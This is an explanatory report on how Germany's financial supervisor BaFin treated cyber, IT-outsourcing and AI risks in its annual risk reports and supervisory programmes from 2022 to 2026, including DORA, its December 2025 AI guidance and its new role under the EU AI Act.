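# AI and digital risks in BaFin's annual risk reports and supervisory priorities, 2022 to 2026

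## What BaFin's risk reports are and where digital risks stand in them

BaFin (Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht) is Germany's financial supervisor. It oversees banks, insurers, asset managers, payment firms and the securities markets. According to BaFin's *Medium-term objectives*, its task is to ensure the proper functioning, stability and integrity of the German financial market and to protect consumers' collective interests. In *Ambitious and transparent*, BaFin's president, Mark Branson (2025), wrote that it has about 3,000 staff and that even 6,000 could not oversee every activity in the market, so BaFin has to set priorities.

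Since March 2022 BaFin has explained many of those priorities in a yearly report, "Risks in BaFin's Focus" (*Risiken im Fokus der BaFin*). The report compiles the risks that BaFin considers most capable of endangering financial stability or the integrity of the financial markets in Germany. The five editions published by the end of January 2026 all deal with digital technology, with topics ranging from cyberattacks and crypto markets to artificial intelligence (AI). Rhein-Zeitung's *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen* (2026) reports that a new law widened BaFin's powers to monitor how financial firms use AI in July 2026, after all five editions had appeared.

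### Origin and objectives

BaFin published the first edition on 2 March 2022. In the accompanying press release, BaFin (2022) announced that the report would appear annually and succeed an older publication, the "Supervisory Priorities" (*Aufsichtsschwerpunkte*). Branson said the report rests on the principle that the greater the risk, the more time and resources BaFin spends on countering it. Including a risk in the report is thus meant to affect where inspectors go and what analysts study.

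The report also served the ten medium-term objectives for 2022 to 2025 that BaFin (2021) had set itself in November 2021. All ten had equal priority, and they absorbed BaFin's earlier digitalisation strategy. Under operational resilience, BaFin undertook to monitor the stability and security of firms' technology platforms, with cyber risks and outsourcing as the main concerns. Under innovation, it undertook to understand how the market uses new technologies and to focus on the use of AI in finance and the challenges this poses for effective supervision.

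The 2022 edition contains only one commitment on AI, which repeats the same sentence almost word for word. In its first year, the report therefore added no inspection, survey or rule on AI to what BaFin had promised a few months earlier.

In June 2025, BaFin presented ten new objectives for 2026 to 2029, replacing the previous ten. Branson said they were based on the earlier set, which BaFin had reviewed and refined. The new objectives no longer mention AI. BaFin now refers to "innovative technologies and business models", takes a positive stance towards them, and promises to analyse what new technologies could mean for supervised firms, consumers and financial stability. The objective on operational resilience is more concrete. BaFin wants to carry out significantly more inspections, review relevant outsourcing arrangements and push firms to reduce critical dependencies, including those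 that could become a problem because of geopolitical conflict. Leaving out AI is weak evidence that BaFin has lost interest in it, since BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, named AI in their joint programme for banks for 2026 to 2028.

### How an edition is built

Each edition has a chapter on every main risk, meaning a risk on which BaFin puts a special focus that year. The chapter describes how damage could arise, gives data where BaFin has them, and ends with a list of what BaFin intends to do, called the "line of approach". The entries in these lists vary a good deal in how firmly they commit BaFin. On money laundering, BaFin (2023) promised at least 75 special inspections in the coming year, a number outsiders can check afterwards. In other entries, BaFin says only that it will continue to observe a development.

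Longer-term trends follow in a separate part. In the first edition, BaFin (2022) called them "future risks" and covered two, digitalisation and sustainability. BaFin explained in the foreword that it separated them because they crystallise over a longer period. It added geopolitical turmoil in 2023. Each trend chapter also includes BaFin's approach to the trend, so a subject can lead to supervisory work without being a main risk. In 2023, for instance, BaFin used the digitalisation chapter to announce checks on AI at selected insurers.

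A trend arrow beside each main risk shows whether BaFin expects it to rise, stay constant or fall, but not how high the risk already is. For example, the 2025 edition gave the real estate markets a horizontal arrow, for constant risk, but described the risks from commercial property as elevated (BaFin, 2025). IT outsourcing had an upward arrow. The digitalisation chapter had no arrow, so the 2025 edition gives no comparable indication of how BaFin expected AI risks to develop.

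BaFin has said in its forewords since 2023 that the order of the main risks is not a ranking, so a cyber chapter's position in fourth or fifth place does not make it less urgent than the property chapter before it. Each year from 2022 to 2025, BaFin also said that not all the scenarios it describes will occur and that new risks may emerge. The reports show which risks BaFin is focusing on, but they contain no probabilities for comparing, say, a cloud failure with a wave of loan defaults.

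### The five editions

The table lists the digital content of each edition. In its last column, fintechs are young companies that offer financial services through new technology, and BigTechs are large technology groups that have entered the same market. Decentralised finance means lending, trading or insurance through automated contracts on a blockchain, without a bank or broker in between. Stablecoins are crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually against the US dollar.

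| Edition | Published | Main risks | Digital main risks | Digitalisation chapter, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 March 2022 | 6 | Cyber risks | Outsourcing, fintechs, BigTechs, AI, crypto |
| 2023 | 23 January 2023 | 6 | Cyberattacks | Crypto, decentralised finance, AI with quantum computing, outdated IT |
| 2024 | 23 January 2024 | 7 | Cyberattacks; concentration in IT outsourcing | AI first |
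| 2025 | 28 January 2025 | 6 | Cyber incidents; concentration in IT outsourcing | AI, quantum computing, crypto |
| 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 6, plus 3 consumer risks | Cyber incidents; concentration in ICT outsourcing | Stablecoins and AI |

BaFin (2024) marked concentration in IT outsourcing as new, which raised the number of main risks from six to seven. A year later BaFin dropped interest rate risk because it considered a sharp rise in rates less likely than before, and the number returned to six. Digital risks thus went from one of the six main risks to two.

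BaFin also renamed the cyber chapter, which referred to "cyberattacks" in 2023 and 2024 and to "cyber incidents" from 2025. The newer term is wider and includes accidental failures as well as malicious acts. BaFin had already counted accidental events among IT security incidents in 2022, so the change is smaller than the new name suggests.

Outsourcing is the only digital subject that has moved from the trends to a chapter of its own, which it has had since 2024. In 2022 BaFin discussed it mainly under digitalisation, as one of several consequences of new business models. In 2023, still under digitalisation, it warned firms against concentration and existential dependence when choosing technologies and partners. In the foreword to the 2024 edition, BaFin (2024) described cyberattacks and growing dependence on a few major IT service providers as the downsides of a faster and more efficient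 financial sector.

AI has not made that move. In 2022 it took up a short passage between BigTechs and crypto, mostly questions about discrimination and whether anyone can retrace what an algorithm has done. In 2023 it came after crypto and decentralised finance and shared a heading with quantum computing. In 2024 and 2025 it opened the chapter. By then BaFin had turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Banks and insurers had already been using older forms of machine learning, which mostly classify or predict, for example by flagging a payment that looks like fraud.

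In *Press Conference “Risks in BaFin’s Focus”, 28 January 2025*, Branson (2025) presented the 2025 edition and chose technological change as one of three topics, alongside the physical risks of climate change and the weak German economy. He mentioned generative AI as a technology with great potential and as a tool for criminals, but he put cyber incidents and major IT failures at the top of his list of risks. He also spent far longer on quantum computers, which could one day break the encryption that banks rely on, than on generative AI.

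BaFin's six main risks for 2026 are corrections on the financial markets, corporate loan defaults, commercial real estate, cyber incidents, concentration in ICT outsourcing, and money laundering and terrorist financing. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks in BaFin's focus 2026* (2026) and JD Supra's *Regulatory Monitoring* (2026) both give this list. SAFE's *BaFin risk report* (2026) matches it in its account of a seminar where Rupert Schaefer, a BaFin executive director, presented the edition. AI is not on the list. It is also not among the three consumer risks, which BaFin included for the first time: over-indebtedness through consumer credit, crypto investments under the influence of social media, and the cost of endowment insurance.

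BaFin does discuss AI as part of other risks, though. Regulation Tomorrow reports that BaFin lists the growing use of AI among the reasons for the cyber threat, and SAFE quotes BaFin questioning whether the "price euphoria" around AI will prove justified in the medium term.

### DORA and the term ICT

The 2026 title uses "ICT" where earlier titles used "IT". ICT stands for information and communication technology, the term EU law uses for IT systems and services. It appears throughout the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025 and sets common rules for how financial firms manage ICT risks, report serious incidents and deal with their ICT suppliers.

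DORA affects BaFin's reports because it gives firms new duties and BaFin new information. A firm must assess the risks of an ICT service before it signs a contract, including how dependent it would become on the supplier, and must monitor those risks for as long as it uses the service. It must also enter all its ICT contracts in a register of information, whether or not the service supports a critical function. BaFin announced in 2025 that it would use these registers to look for concentrations across the sector. Financial firms report serious incidents to BaFin, the reporting hub for the German financial sector. Joint teams led by the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, securities and insurance examine the most important suppliers directly, and BaFin takes part. An AI service that a bank buys from a cloud company can fall under DORA's rules on ICT suppliers, although DORA is not a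 law about AI.

### The national supervisory programme

The risk report covers the whole financial sector. Banks also have a separate document, the national supervisory programme, which BaFin and the Bundesbank agree on each year. It applies to banks under national supervision, broadly the smaller and medium-sized ones. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the large banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the euro area's joint system of banking supervision.

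The two authorities first assess the risks and then decide on measures against them. They take the priorities of the Single Supervisory Mechanism into account, so an ECB concern can affect how a small savings bank is supervised through the national programme. The ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028 focus on banks' resilience to geopolitical and macro-financial uncertainty and on their operational resilience, particularly in ICT. The German programme has much the same emphasis.

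The Bundesbank's *National supervisory programme 2024-26* already listed IT security as one of four priorities for 2024. The measures were closer dialogue with banks with high cyber or IT risk and more scrutiny of outsourcing and of projects that move systems between platforms, partly through on-site inspections and partly by telling the auditors of annual accounts what to examine. AI did not appear. The medium-term part paired digital transformation with demographic change and included plans to analyse banks' strategies for both.

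Two years later, the Bundesbank's *National supervisory programme 2026-28* kept IT security as one of three priorities, alongside the economic environment and governance, and defined it more precisely. Supervisors now want to identify where reliance on third-party providers, "especially cloud providers", is concentrated, and to check whether selected banks and their IT service providers have put DORA into practice. The programme lists digital transformation separately among its medium-term priorities and singles out the use of AI for analysis and assessment.

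Both documents therefore treat AI as a longer-term development that supervisors want to understand, while they list cyber risk and outsourcing for immediate action. This separation may be hard to maintain in practice. *Aufsichtliche Prioritäten 2026* (2026), the Bundesbank's slides of 7 May 2026 on the year's priorities, states in its heading on IT and operational risks that AI speeds up the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The slides thus include AI in the current year's work on IT security, where the written programme had not mentioned it.

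## AI used by banks and insurers: opaque decisions, discrimination and false output

BaFin first covered AI in the 2022 edition of its risk reports, where it wrote that insurers could already assess the risk of some new business and handle some claims without human involvement. It asked how to prevent such systems from discriminating against customers or groups of customers, and how customers, financial firms and supervisors could understand and retrace what an algorithm had done. The same problem arises with the internal models that banks and insurers use to calculate how much capital they need.

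These audiences need different explanations. A customer whose claim was rejected wants the reason for that decision, in terms they can dispute. The insurer has to know whether the system works across all its claims, and a supervisor has to be able to check the insurer's evidence. BaFin did not separate these needs in 2022 and left both questions open.

### How BaFin's wording changed

A year later, BaFin wrote that the results of AI and machine learning are often hard to retrace, depending on the technical design. It said firms therefore need careful governance, meaning internal rules, responsibilities and controls, to avoid hidden bias and misuse of the technology.

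BaFin went further in the *Digitalisation* chapter of its 2024 edition. It called the decision-making of many AI models "somewhat opaque" and said firms should use AI models only "when such a lack of clarity can be avoided". It also covered generative AI for the first time. Because these systems work with probabilities, they can produce false statements or present incorrect information as fact. Such errors are hard to recognise because a wrong sentence can be as fluent as a correct one. BaFin saw liability and reputational risks, above all where firms use generative AI without additional filters or human checks. It listed copyright infringement among the problems that governance should prevent.

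The 2025 edition omits the condition but describes the problem more harshly. BaFin's *Digitalisation* chapter for that year describes AI models as "often not explainable" and difficult to verify. It traces bias to imbalances or prejudices in the data and warns that discrimination harms customers and exposes providers and operators of AI to liability. The chapter doesn't repeat the warnings about false statements and copyright, and its AI passage no longer mentions governance.

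If models are often unexplainable and firms may use only those whose opacity they can avoid, the two texts together rule out many models, probably including most large language models. Yet in 2025 BaFin described firms testing these models and raised no objection. One could also read the 2024 condition more loosely. A firm might avoid opacity by choosing a simpler model, adding tools that explain individual results, or having an employee make the final decision. BaFin did not say which of these would be enough.

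The omission is only weak evidence that BaFin relaxed its position. Neither edition is a legal rule, and the 2025 edition may have set no condition because it announced updated expectations on AI. Still, a bank that read only the latest edition would have found a warning about unexplainable models but no guidance on when not to use them.

Regulation Tomorrow's description of the 2026 edition is more general. It reports BaFin's view that advancing digitalisation increases both the risk of misuse and operational risks, which arise from internal processes, systems or human error.

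### What firms use AI for

The 2025 edition gives the most complete list of AI uses of any of the risk reports. Many generative AI projects were still tests or pilots, and firms mostly tried out large language models as assistants. Common examples were internal chatbots, tools for preparing documents and coding assistants. BaFin described the use of generative AI in customer contact as relatively limited.

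Banks and insurers already used older forms of AI and machine learning in back-office work and to detect money laundering and fraud. Insurers also used them to process claims without human involvement, a practice whose German name translates literally as "dark processing". In risk management, these tools helped process data and validate risk models. Securities firms used them in trading, advice and compliance.

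BaFin's December 2025 guidance on the use of AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, mentions banks that predict which customers will leave, and AI that helps loan officers examine a borrower's annual accounts. Insurers can adjust prices to individual risks, in some cases with real-time data such as driving behaviour. They also use AI to help pay small claims automatically. According to the guidance, most applications are in the areas where efficiency gains are greatest. For insurers, these are customer communication and the processing of claims and benefits.

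The statement about customer contact eleven months earlier concerned only generative AI, while the guidance covers all AI, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Insurers pay some claims automatically, but neither text contains any figures, including how many claims they settle this way or how often customers successfully dispute the result.

### How an automated claims decision can go wrong

A hypothetical household insurance claim shows where the risks arise. A customer reports a damaged laptop and uploads a photo and a repair invoice. The insurer's software reads the documents, checks them against the policy and estimates a reasonable repair cost. A second model compares the claim with past cases to calculate a fraud score. If the amount and the score are both low, the system pays at once. Otherwise it sends the file to an employee or offers the customer less.

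A fraud model can become biased long before this customer files a claim. Suppose the insurer received 1,000 claims from each of two districts, and 2 percent were fraudulent in each. Its investigators checked a random 10 percent of claims from the first district and 40 percent from the second. If they caught every fraud in the claims they checked, they found about two cases in the first district and eight in the second. A model that treats all unchecked claims as honest will learn that fraud is four times as common in the second district, although the true rates are equal. It will then send more of that district's claims for investigation, which adds to the distortion in the records.

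Removing customers' origin and income from the data does not stop the model from putting a group at a disadvantage, because a customer's address may be closely related to both.

The score can be opaque to the employee who uses it. The employee may see a value of 0.83 without learning that the customer's address contributed most of it, and may follow the recommendation for lack of anything specific to question. If a language model then writes the letter to the customer, it can add a false statement, for example by citing an exclusion that the policy does not contain.

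Honest customers are harmed first, through delays, extra demands for proof or lower payments. If the pattern comes to light, the insurer faces liability and damage to its reputation, and the company that supplied the model may too. Each customer sees only their own decision, so even a good explanation of it might not reveal the discrimination. The insurer has the data to find it, by comparing results between groups and by investigating a random sample at the same rate in both districts. Nobody outside the firm can easily run these checks, which is the practical argument for BaFin's emphasis on governance in 2023 and 2024.

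### What BaFin promised and what followed

BaFin followed its general commitment of 2022 with its most specific promise on AI in the 2023 edition. It said it would check how selected insurers comply with supervisory requirements when they use machine learning and AI. It did not say how many insurers it would check or give a date for results. The digitalisation chapters of 2024 and 2025 do not mention the checks again. Findings would have been useful because insurers were BaFin's original example of firms that let software decide alone.

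In 2024 BaFin promised a close dialogue with the industry to learn how firms use AI and assess the risks more precisely, particularly those of generative AI. Fiedler (2026) reports in *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* that BaFin had already set up an AI roundtable in 2023 with representatives of the financial industry, the Bundesbank, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for networks such as telecommunications and energy. The roundtable lets BaFin learn about new applications and explain requirements early. It is a softer instrument than an inspection because firms can choose what they present.

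In the 2025 edition, BaFin again made a firmer commitment. It said it would analyse supervised firms' current practices and plans for AI and machine learning, communicate updated expectations on that basis and assess the risks. The guidance of December 2025, which drew on conversations with financial firms, delivers part of this. It contains an overview of uses and a good deal of advice, but explicitly states that it defines no supervisory expectations.

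### The guidance of December 2025

The guidance, dated 18 December 2025, explains how firms can apply DORA to AI. BaFin addresses it mainly to banks and insurers that must meet DORA's full requirements for managing ICT risk. It does not cover firms under the simplified regime.

The guidance treats an AI system as a combination of hardware, software and infrastructure with a built-in mathematical model, which counts as software. Firms should therefore include AI in their existing ICT risk management, with stricter controls where it supports a critical or important function. An AI assistant that works under full human supervision and has no part in decisions needs lighter controls.

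The advice covers an AI system from its first data to its removal. Before introducing AI, a firm should check whether its processes are suited to it and decide who is responsible for using AI results in decisions. During development, it should take training data from trustworthy sources, look for known weaknesses in software libraries and record each version of the model, so that it can trace errors and reproduce results. The same rules apply to code whether people or AI assistants write it.

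How an AI system should be tested depends on how critical it is. BaFin suggests simulated attacks and stress tests with data that differ greatly from the usual pattern. Language models are harder to test than software built for one purpose, because people can use them for almost anything and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. One method is to ask the model test questions and have a person or another model evaluate the answers.

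Once an AI system is running, firms should monitor it for unusual behaviour and, depending on the risk, log its decisions, model versions and training data as far as data protection law allows. For critical functions, BaFin recommends thresholds that indicate when the system is malfunctioning. Recovery plans should cover AI, and firms may have to report a serious AI failure as an ICT incident. Firms should permanently delete retired models and deactivate old versions to prevent misuse.

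In the hypothetical claims case, complete logs would help the insurer reconstruct why the customer received a low offer, but would not show whether the decision was fair. The guidance does not cover the model's mathematical method, data or validation, which are central to assessing fairness. BaFin also points out that DORA protects the integrity of data but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as completeness or representativeness. Secure fraud records from the two districts could therefore still be misleading.

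An appended case study on an AI assistant for employees also classes hallucinations, a language model's convincing but false statements, as a challenge without direct relevance to ICT risk. Some of the measures recommended in the case study would still help, including data checks against bias, tools that explain the assistant's answers and human review of security-critical recommendations. These are examples, and a firm may choose other measures that fit its situation better.

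Lawyers have read the guidance as more demanding than its wording. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) tells firms that AI systems "must be fully embedded" in their existing frameworks for ICT governance, testing and suppliers, and refers to heightened supervisory scrutiny. BaFin calls the guidance non-binding help and says it is not a binding interpretation of DORA.

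The two positions differ less than they appear to. Where BaFin uses "must" and cites an article of DORA, EU law imposes the duty regardless of the guidance. For example, DORA requires firms to review their ICT risk framework at least once a year, and that framework must cover AI systems. Where BaFin calls a measure sensible or advisable, a firm can achieve the same protection another way. It would be wise to record why, since an inspector will probably know the guidance.

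BaFin has continued to raise the problems that the guidance does not cover. In May 2026 Julia Wiens, the executive director for insurance supervision, said at an industry event that insurers must deal systematically with unsuitable training data, limited explainability and incorrect results, according to Fiedler. She expected insurers to use AI in sensitive areas such as pricing and claims.

### BaFin's role under the EU AI Act

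The EU's AI Act gives BaFin a more direct way to deal with discrimination. The act bans certain practices, requires transparency for some systems and sets strict rules for "high-risk" AI. Each member state needs market surveillance authorities to check compliance. According to the German government's bill, published by the Bundestag, member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025.

Germany's law implementing the AI Act came almost a year late. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) consented on 10 July, and the law entered into force on 29 July, the day after publication.

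The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes BaFin responsible for AI systems that are directly connected with a regulated financial activity and are supplied or used by one of the listed types of supervised firm. These firms include the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. The Bundesnetzagentur is the general authority for other AI systems and runs the central complaints office, which forwards complaints about financial AI to BaFin.

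BaFin began this work when the law took effect. It now monitors the bans and the transparency duties, for instance when a firm uses a chatbot with customers. Reuters reports that BaFin can impose fines, and that the prohibited practices include collecting and analysing sensitive information in ways that could put people at an unfair disadvantage. *German banks and insurers warned to avoid AI shortcomings* (Boguslawski and Coyle, 2026) cites a BaFin official who put the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover in "extreme" cases.

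The requirements for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, like most of the act, but now start in December 2027. In its text amending the act, the Council of the European Union names among the problems delays in the technical standards that providers of high-risk systems were supposed to use to meet their obligations. As of December 2026, firms therefore have another year before BaFin begins to check them against the high-risk rules.

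In finance, high-risk AI mainly means systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, or that assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A system that handles the hypothetical laptop claim does neither. Automated claims handling, one of BaFin's earliest examples, may therefore stay outside the strictest rules even after December 2027, unless the system counts as high-risk for another reason.

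Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's department for cyber risks and technology, said it would review a sample of applications that many firms use in particularly relevant areas, rather than every system. Retail Banker International quoted him as saying of the mandate, "it is not supervision; it is monitoring".

The choice of sample will matter a great deal, because a credit-scoring product that dozens of banks share is an obvious candidate, while a model that one insurer built for itself could go unexamined for years. Branson nevertheless said BaFin would ensure that AI does not lead to discrimination against anyone.

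The banking industry objected to the division of responsibilities before the law passed. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the umbrella body of the German banking associations, called split oversight inefficient in a March 2026 letter, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). BaFin would monitor a bank's credit checks and the Bundesnetzagentur would monitor its recruitment software, although banks usually manage both under a single risk framework. The associations wanted BaFin to monitor all AI in banks and proposed deleting the words that limit its role to regulated financial activities, but Parliament kept them. The split has a rationale, since people applying for a job at a bank face much the same risks as applicants elsewhere, and one authority can treat them alike.

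The associations also criticised the AI Act's requirements as extensive and in parts formalistic. BaFin's public position is more relaxed. Obermöller told the industry that the act sets only guard rails and leaves plenty of room for innovation, and Fiedler reports BaFin's view that existing structures, including those for DORA, will make compliance easier. These structures could plausibly help with documentation and security, but testing a credit model for discrimination requires data and skills that DORA compliance does not provide.

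Another concern is whether BaFin is independent enough to supervise financial AI. Langenbucher (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, pointed out that the AI Act requires an independent authority, which could be a problem when a country gives the role to its financial supervisor. For high-risk AI in areas such as law enforcement, border management and justice, the German law creates an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur whose members may not take instructions. The paragraph that assigns financial AI to BaFin contains no such safeguard.

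## Cyberattacks and IT failures, and what AI adds to them

An IT failure can stop thousands of people from making payments at once, whereas a biased claims model harms customers one decision at a time. BaFin has given cyber risk its own chapter since 2022 but first mentioned AI in that chapter in 2025. By May 2026, it attributed the growth in cyber risks to advances in AI.

### From an IT failure to a bank run

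In 2022 BaFin wrote that nearly all essential processes at supervised firms depend on working IT. A cyber incident can therefore stop a critical function such as payments. If that happens, customers of the affected bank cannot pay their rent or their suppliers, and the damage spreads to businesses outside the financial sector.

An incident is more dangerous when it hits several financial firms at once, which can happen when they share a supplier. BaFin pointed out in 2023 that multi-client service providers, IT companies that each serve many financial firms, are hard to replace at short notice.

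According to BaFin's *Risks arising from cyber incidents with serious consequences* (2025), inaccessible systems, leaked data and high losses can damage the reputation of the whole industry. Customers may then lose trust and withdraw their money, in the extreme case through a bank run. A run can bring down even a bank with sound loans, because most of its deposits are tied up in long-term loans and it cannot get the money back in days.

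BaFin also describes how cyberattacks can harm banks more slowly, through their borrowers. If an attack ruins a manufacturer, its bank loses the loan. BaFin cites an August 2024 survey by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, in which 65 percent of companies feared that cyberattacks could threaten their existence, up from 52 percent a year earlier. The survey measured only companies' fears, and BaFin gave no figure for loans lost this way.

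BaFin's *Risks arising from cyberattacks with serious consequences* (2024) gives the best example of the faster route. In 2023 criminals attacked an institution that helped to clear trades in US government bonds, which means processing them between the deal and the final exchange of money and securities. Although the institution was only one of several points in the chain, its customers could barely trade or clear. Staff prevented major disruption by using complicated manual workarounds.

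This case supports the first two steps, since a critical function failed and several firms suffered at once, but not the last step, a bank run. None of BaFin's cyber chapters from 2022 to 2025 describes an IT incident that led to one. It is also unclear when a run would begin, because customers need working systems to move most of their money. The risk might be greatest after the systems return, if the bank cannot explain what happened.

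### The causes BaFin named before AI

In 2022 BaFin expected cyber risks to grow for several reasons. Firms were digitalising and using more outside suppliers. The pandemic had sent many employees home to work, which gave attackers more possible ways in. Attacks presumably run by states were also becoming more common.

A year later BaFin wrote that the war in Ukraine had increased the risk of serious attacks when "viewed in the abstract". It had found no significant number of successful attacks in the German financial sector, even after the war began. It still called the threat very high because financial firms work with money and sensitive data, which attract criminals.

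Branson was blunter in public. The News International's *German finance watchdog sees 'very big' risk of cyberattacks* quotes him as calling the risk of attacks and internal IT security incidents "very big and very present". He asked whether the sector was prepared for a really serious incident and admitted that they did not know.

The 2023 edition also drew attention to ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's data so that attackers can demand payment to unlock it. In 2024 BaFin called it the most serious threat and described two German cases. In one, attackers took bank customers' data from a service provider that handled account switching. In the other, a company that works with many banks had to shut down its server for a long time. The company could not take on new business and had to process everything on paper. The attackers later published stolen personal data on the darknet.

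By then BaFin no longer mentioned home working and instead blamed digitalisation, well-organised criminals and geopolitical tensions. It did not mention AI in the 2024 cyber chapter, although it opened the digitalisation chapter of the same edition with the topic.

### Generative AI as a target and a tool

In 2025 BaFin wrote that generative AI increases the risk of effective cyberattacks in two ways. One is that firms using it give attackers new weak points to exploit. BaFin gave no examples, but an obvious one is an internal assistant with access to confidential documents, which someone might manipulate into revealing them. In its guidance of December 2025, BaFin later addressed this risk by telling firms to include AI in their ICT risk management.

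Criminals also use generative AI to write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other data. Bank employees can no longer rely on clumsy German to recognise a fraudulent email. Generative AI also helps criminals develop malicious code, and they can use it to produce deepfakes, which are manipulated images, recordings or videos meant to win a victim's trust.

BaFin had little evidence for these dangers. It did not identify any attack on a German financial firm involving AI. The new variant of phishing it described was low-tech, with criminals mailing fake paper letters with QR codes that led to fraudulent websites. The lack of identified cases does not prove that AI was unimportant, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. But the 2025 warning was a forecast based on what the technology can do, and BaFin had no count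 of AI-assisted attacks to support it.

The same chapter gives more space to the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. Criminals can already collect encrypted data and store it until they have a machine that can read it. BaFin therefore told firms to identify vulnerable data now and draw up a schedule for protecting it, for example with encryption methods that can withstand quantum computers.

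### What the incident reports measure

BaFin's incident figures for 2024 come from an older EU reporting duty that applied only to banks and payment processors and only to incidents affecting payment services. In the first three quarters of the year, BaFin received about 258 reports, significantly more than in earlier years. Service providers caused about 67 percent of the reported incidents, or roughly 173. Security incidents, including cyberattacks, accounted for about 2.3 percent, or six. Most incidents resulted from system, process or human errors.

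The number of reports can exceed the number of events, however. If a provider's system fails and 30 banks cannot process payments, BaFin may receive 30 reports. BaFin attributed the rise in 2024 mainly to problems at IT and payment service providers, several of which affected more than one financial firm.

The share attributed to providers can depend heavily on whether reports or events are counted. If, hypothetically, 20 provider failures had produced all 173 provider-related reports, and each of the other 85 reports had described a separate event, providers would have caused 19 percent of the 105 events, despite accounting for 67 percent of the reports. BaFin did not publish the number of events, so its figure is much more informative about how often firms suffer through their suppliers than about how often suppliers fail.

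There were only six security reports in nine months, although BaFin called the threat "very high" and rising. BaFin said the low number did not mean there were few attacks. It suggested that firms may have fended off the attacks, that the attacks may not have affected payment services, or that the effects may have been too small to require a report.

If firms stopped most attacks, their defences work, and a serious breach is less likely than the number of attempts suggests. But the figures would also miss attacks that hit something other than payments. In June 2024, for example, attackers stole the addresses, account details and tax data of tens of thousands of customers from a subsidiary of a major German bank, and such a theft can happen without disrupting payments. BaFin did not say how much each explanation contributed.

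BaFin considers a successful cyberattack less likely than an ordinary system failure, but potentially far more damaging. Past losses alone would hardly justify BaFin's level of concern. It cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that cyber incidents have cost the financial sector almost $12 billion since 2004, or about $600 million a year worldwide, which is modest for an industry of this size.

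BaFin's case rests mostly on the possibility of an attack that stops a function many firms depend on. This has not yet happened in Germany, but a few years without such an attack cannot rule it out. The argument for a "very high" rating would be easier to test if BaFin published how many attacks firms had detected and how far the attackers got.

### The first DORA figures

DORA replaced the old reporting duty in January 2025. It also covers insurers, investment firms and others, and has a much stronger focus on cyberattacks, so BaFin expected to register more security incidents. In July 2025, staff of BaFin and the Bundesbank stated in the slides *DORA als Antwort auf steigende Cyberbedrohungen* (Kleinknecht-Dennart and Schäfer, 2025) that the share of cyber incidents among reports to supervisors was rising.

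Baker Tilly's *One year of DORA* (2026) reports from a BaFin event on 4 December 2025 that firms had notified the regulator of more than 600 serious ICT incidents in the previous twelve months, none of which had caused major damage to the system. That is more than 50 a month, compared with about 29 a month in 2024. Many more types of firm now have to report and the criteria have changed, so the increase does not mean that IT failures almost doubled.

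EU-wide figures give a better idea of what share of incidents are attacks. EIOPA's *ESAs Joint Report on major ICT-related incidents in 2025* (2026) is the first annual overview by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. The Spanish securities regulator CNMV puts the total at 3,383 major incidents. *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread* (Sikder, 2026) puts the share of cyber incidents at 10 percent, or about 340.

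That share is more than four times the 2.3 percent in BaFin's payment data. The difference fits BaFin's prediction that DORA would reveal more attacks, but it does not prove that the threat is growing, because the two figures cover different countries, firms and types of incident. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* notes that one event can still trigger several reports because many institutions use the same ICT providers. Even under the broader rules, about nine in ten major incidents were not cyber incidents.

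### Inspections, reporting and crisis exercises

BaFin first responded by inspecting firms. In 2022 it promised more dedicated IT inspections and closer checks on IT security in its routine supervision. In 2023 it said it would continue to examine whether selected firms, including crypto custodians and payment companies, were prepared for cyber risks. It gave no target number in either year, so outsiders could not check whether it had done enough.

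The cyber chapters of 2024 and 2025 put more emphasis on sharing information and preparing for a crisis. BaFin became the central reporting hub in mid-January 2025, as it had announced in 2023. If several banks report similar problems within hours, BaFin can recognise a common cause and warn others, which no single bank could do.

BaFin also wants to use the reports to compile an overview of cyber risks in the financial sector, covering threats, weak points and successful attacks. It announced this plan in 2024 and again in 2025, and Regulation Tomorrow lists it among the plans for 2026. BaFin may be repeating it only because the task is permanent.

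BaFin also set up a cyber roundtable in 2024 to exchange information with firms quickly in a crisis. In 2025 it opened the roundtable to medium-sized firms and began using it outside crises as well. BaFin runs exercises that simulate cyberattacks, and checks whether certain firms carry out the threat-led penetration tests that DORA requires of them. In these tests, hired specialists imitate real attackers to find out how far they can get.

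Because attacks can cross borders, BaFin also began in 2025 to introduce the EU's Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework with other national and European supervisors. The framework is meant to help authorities communicate when an incident threatens financial stability. It could help limit a loss of trust after a breach, for instance by keeping two supervisors from giving the public conflicting accounts, but it cannot prevent the breach itself.

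Firms remain responsible for their own defences, including those that depend on suppliers. Kleinknecht-Dennart and Schäfer use the example of an attacker who steals a service provider's login details and uses them to reach a financial firm. They advise firms to check a provider's security before choosing it, know exactly where its systems connect to their own, and test their emergency plans. The provider should report incidents without being asked.

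### From a constant arrow to the warning of May 2026

BaFin gave cyber incidents an upward arrow in 2025. *BaFin publishes its 2026 Risks in Focus* (Huertas, 2026) lists the arrow as constant in the January 2026 edition, so BaFin expected no further rise, though Huertas adds that the threat remained high and that geopolitical tensions and new AI-enabled forms of attack made it worse.

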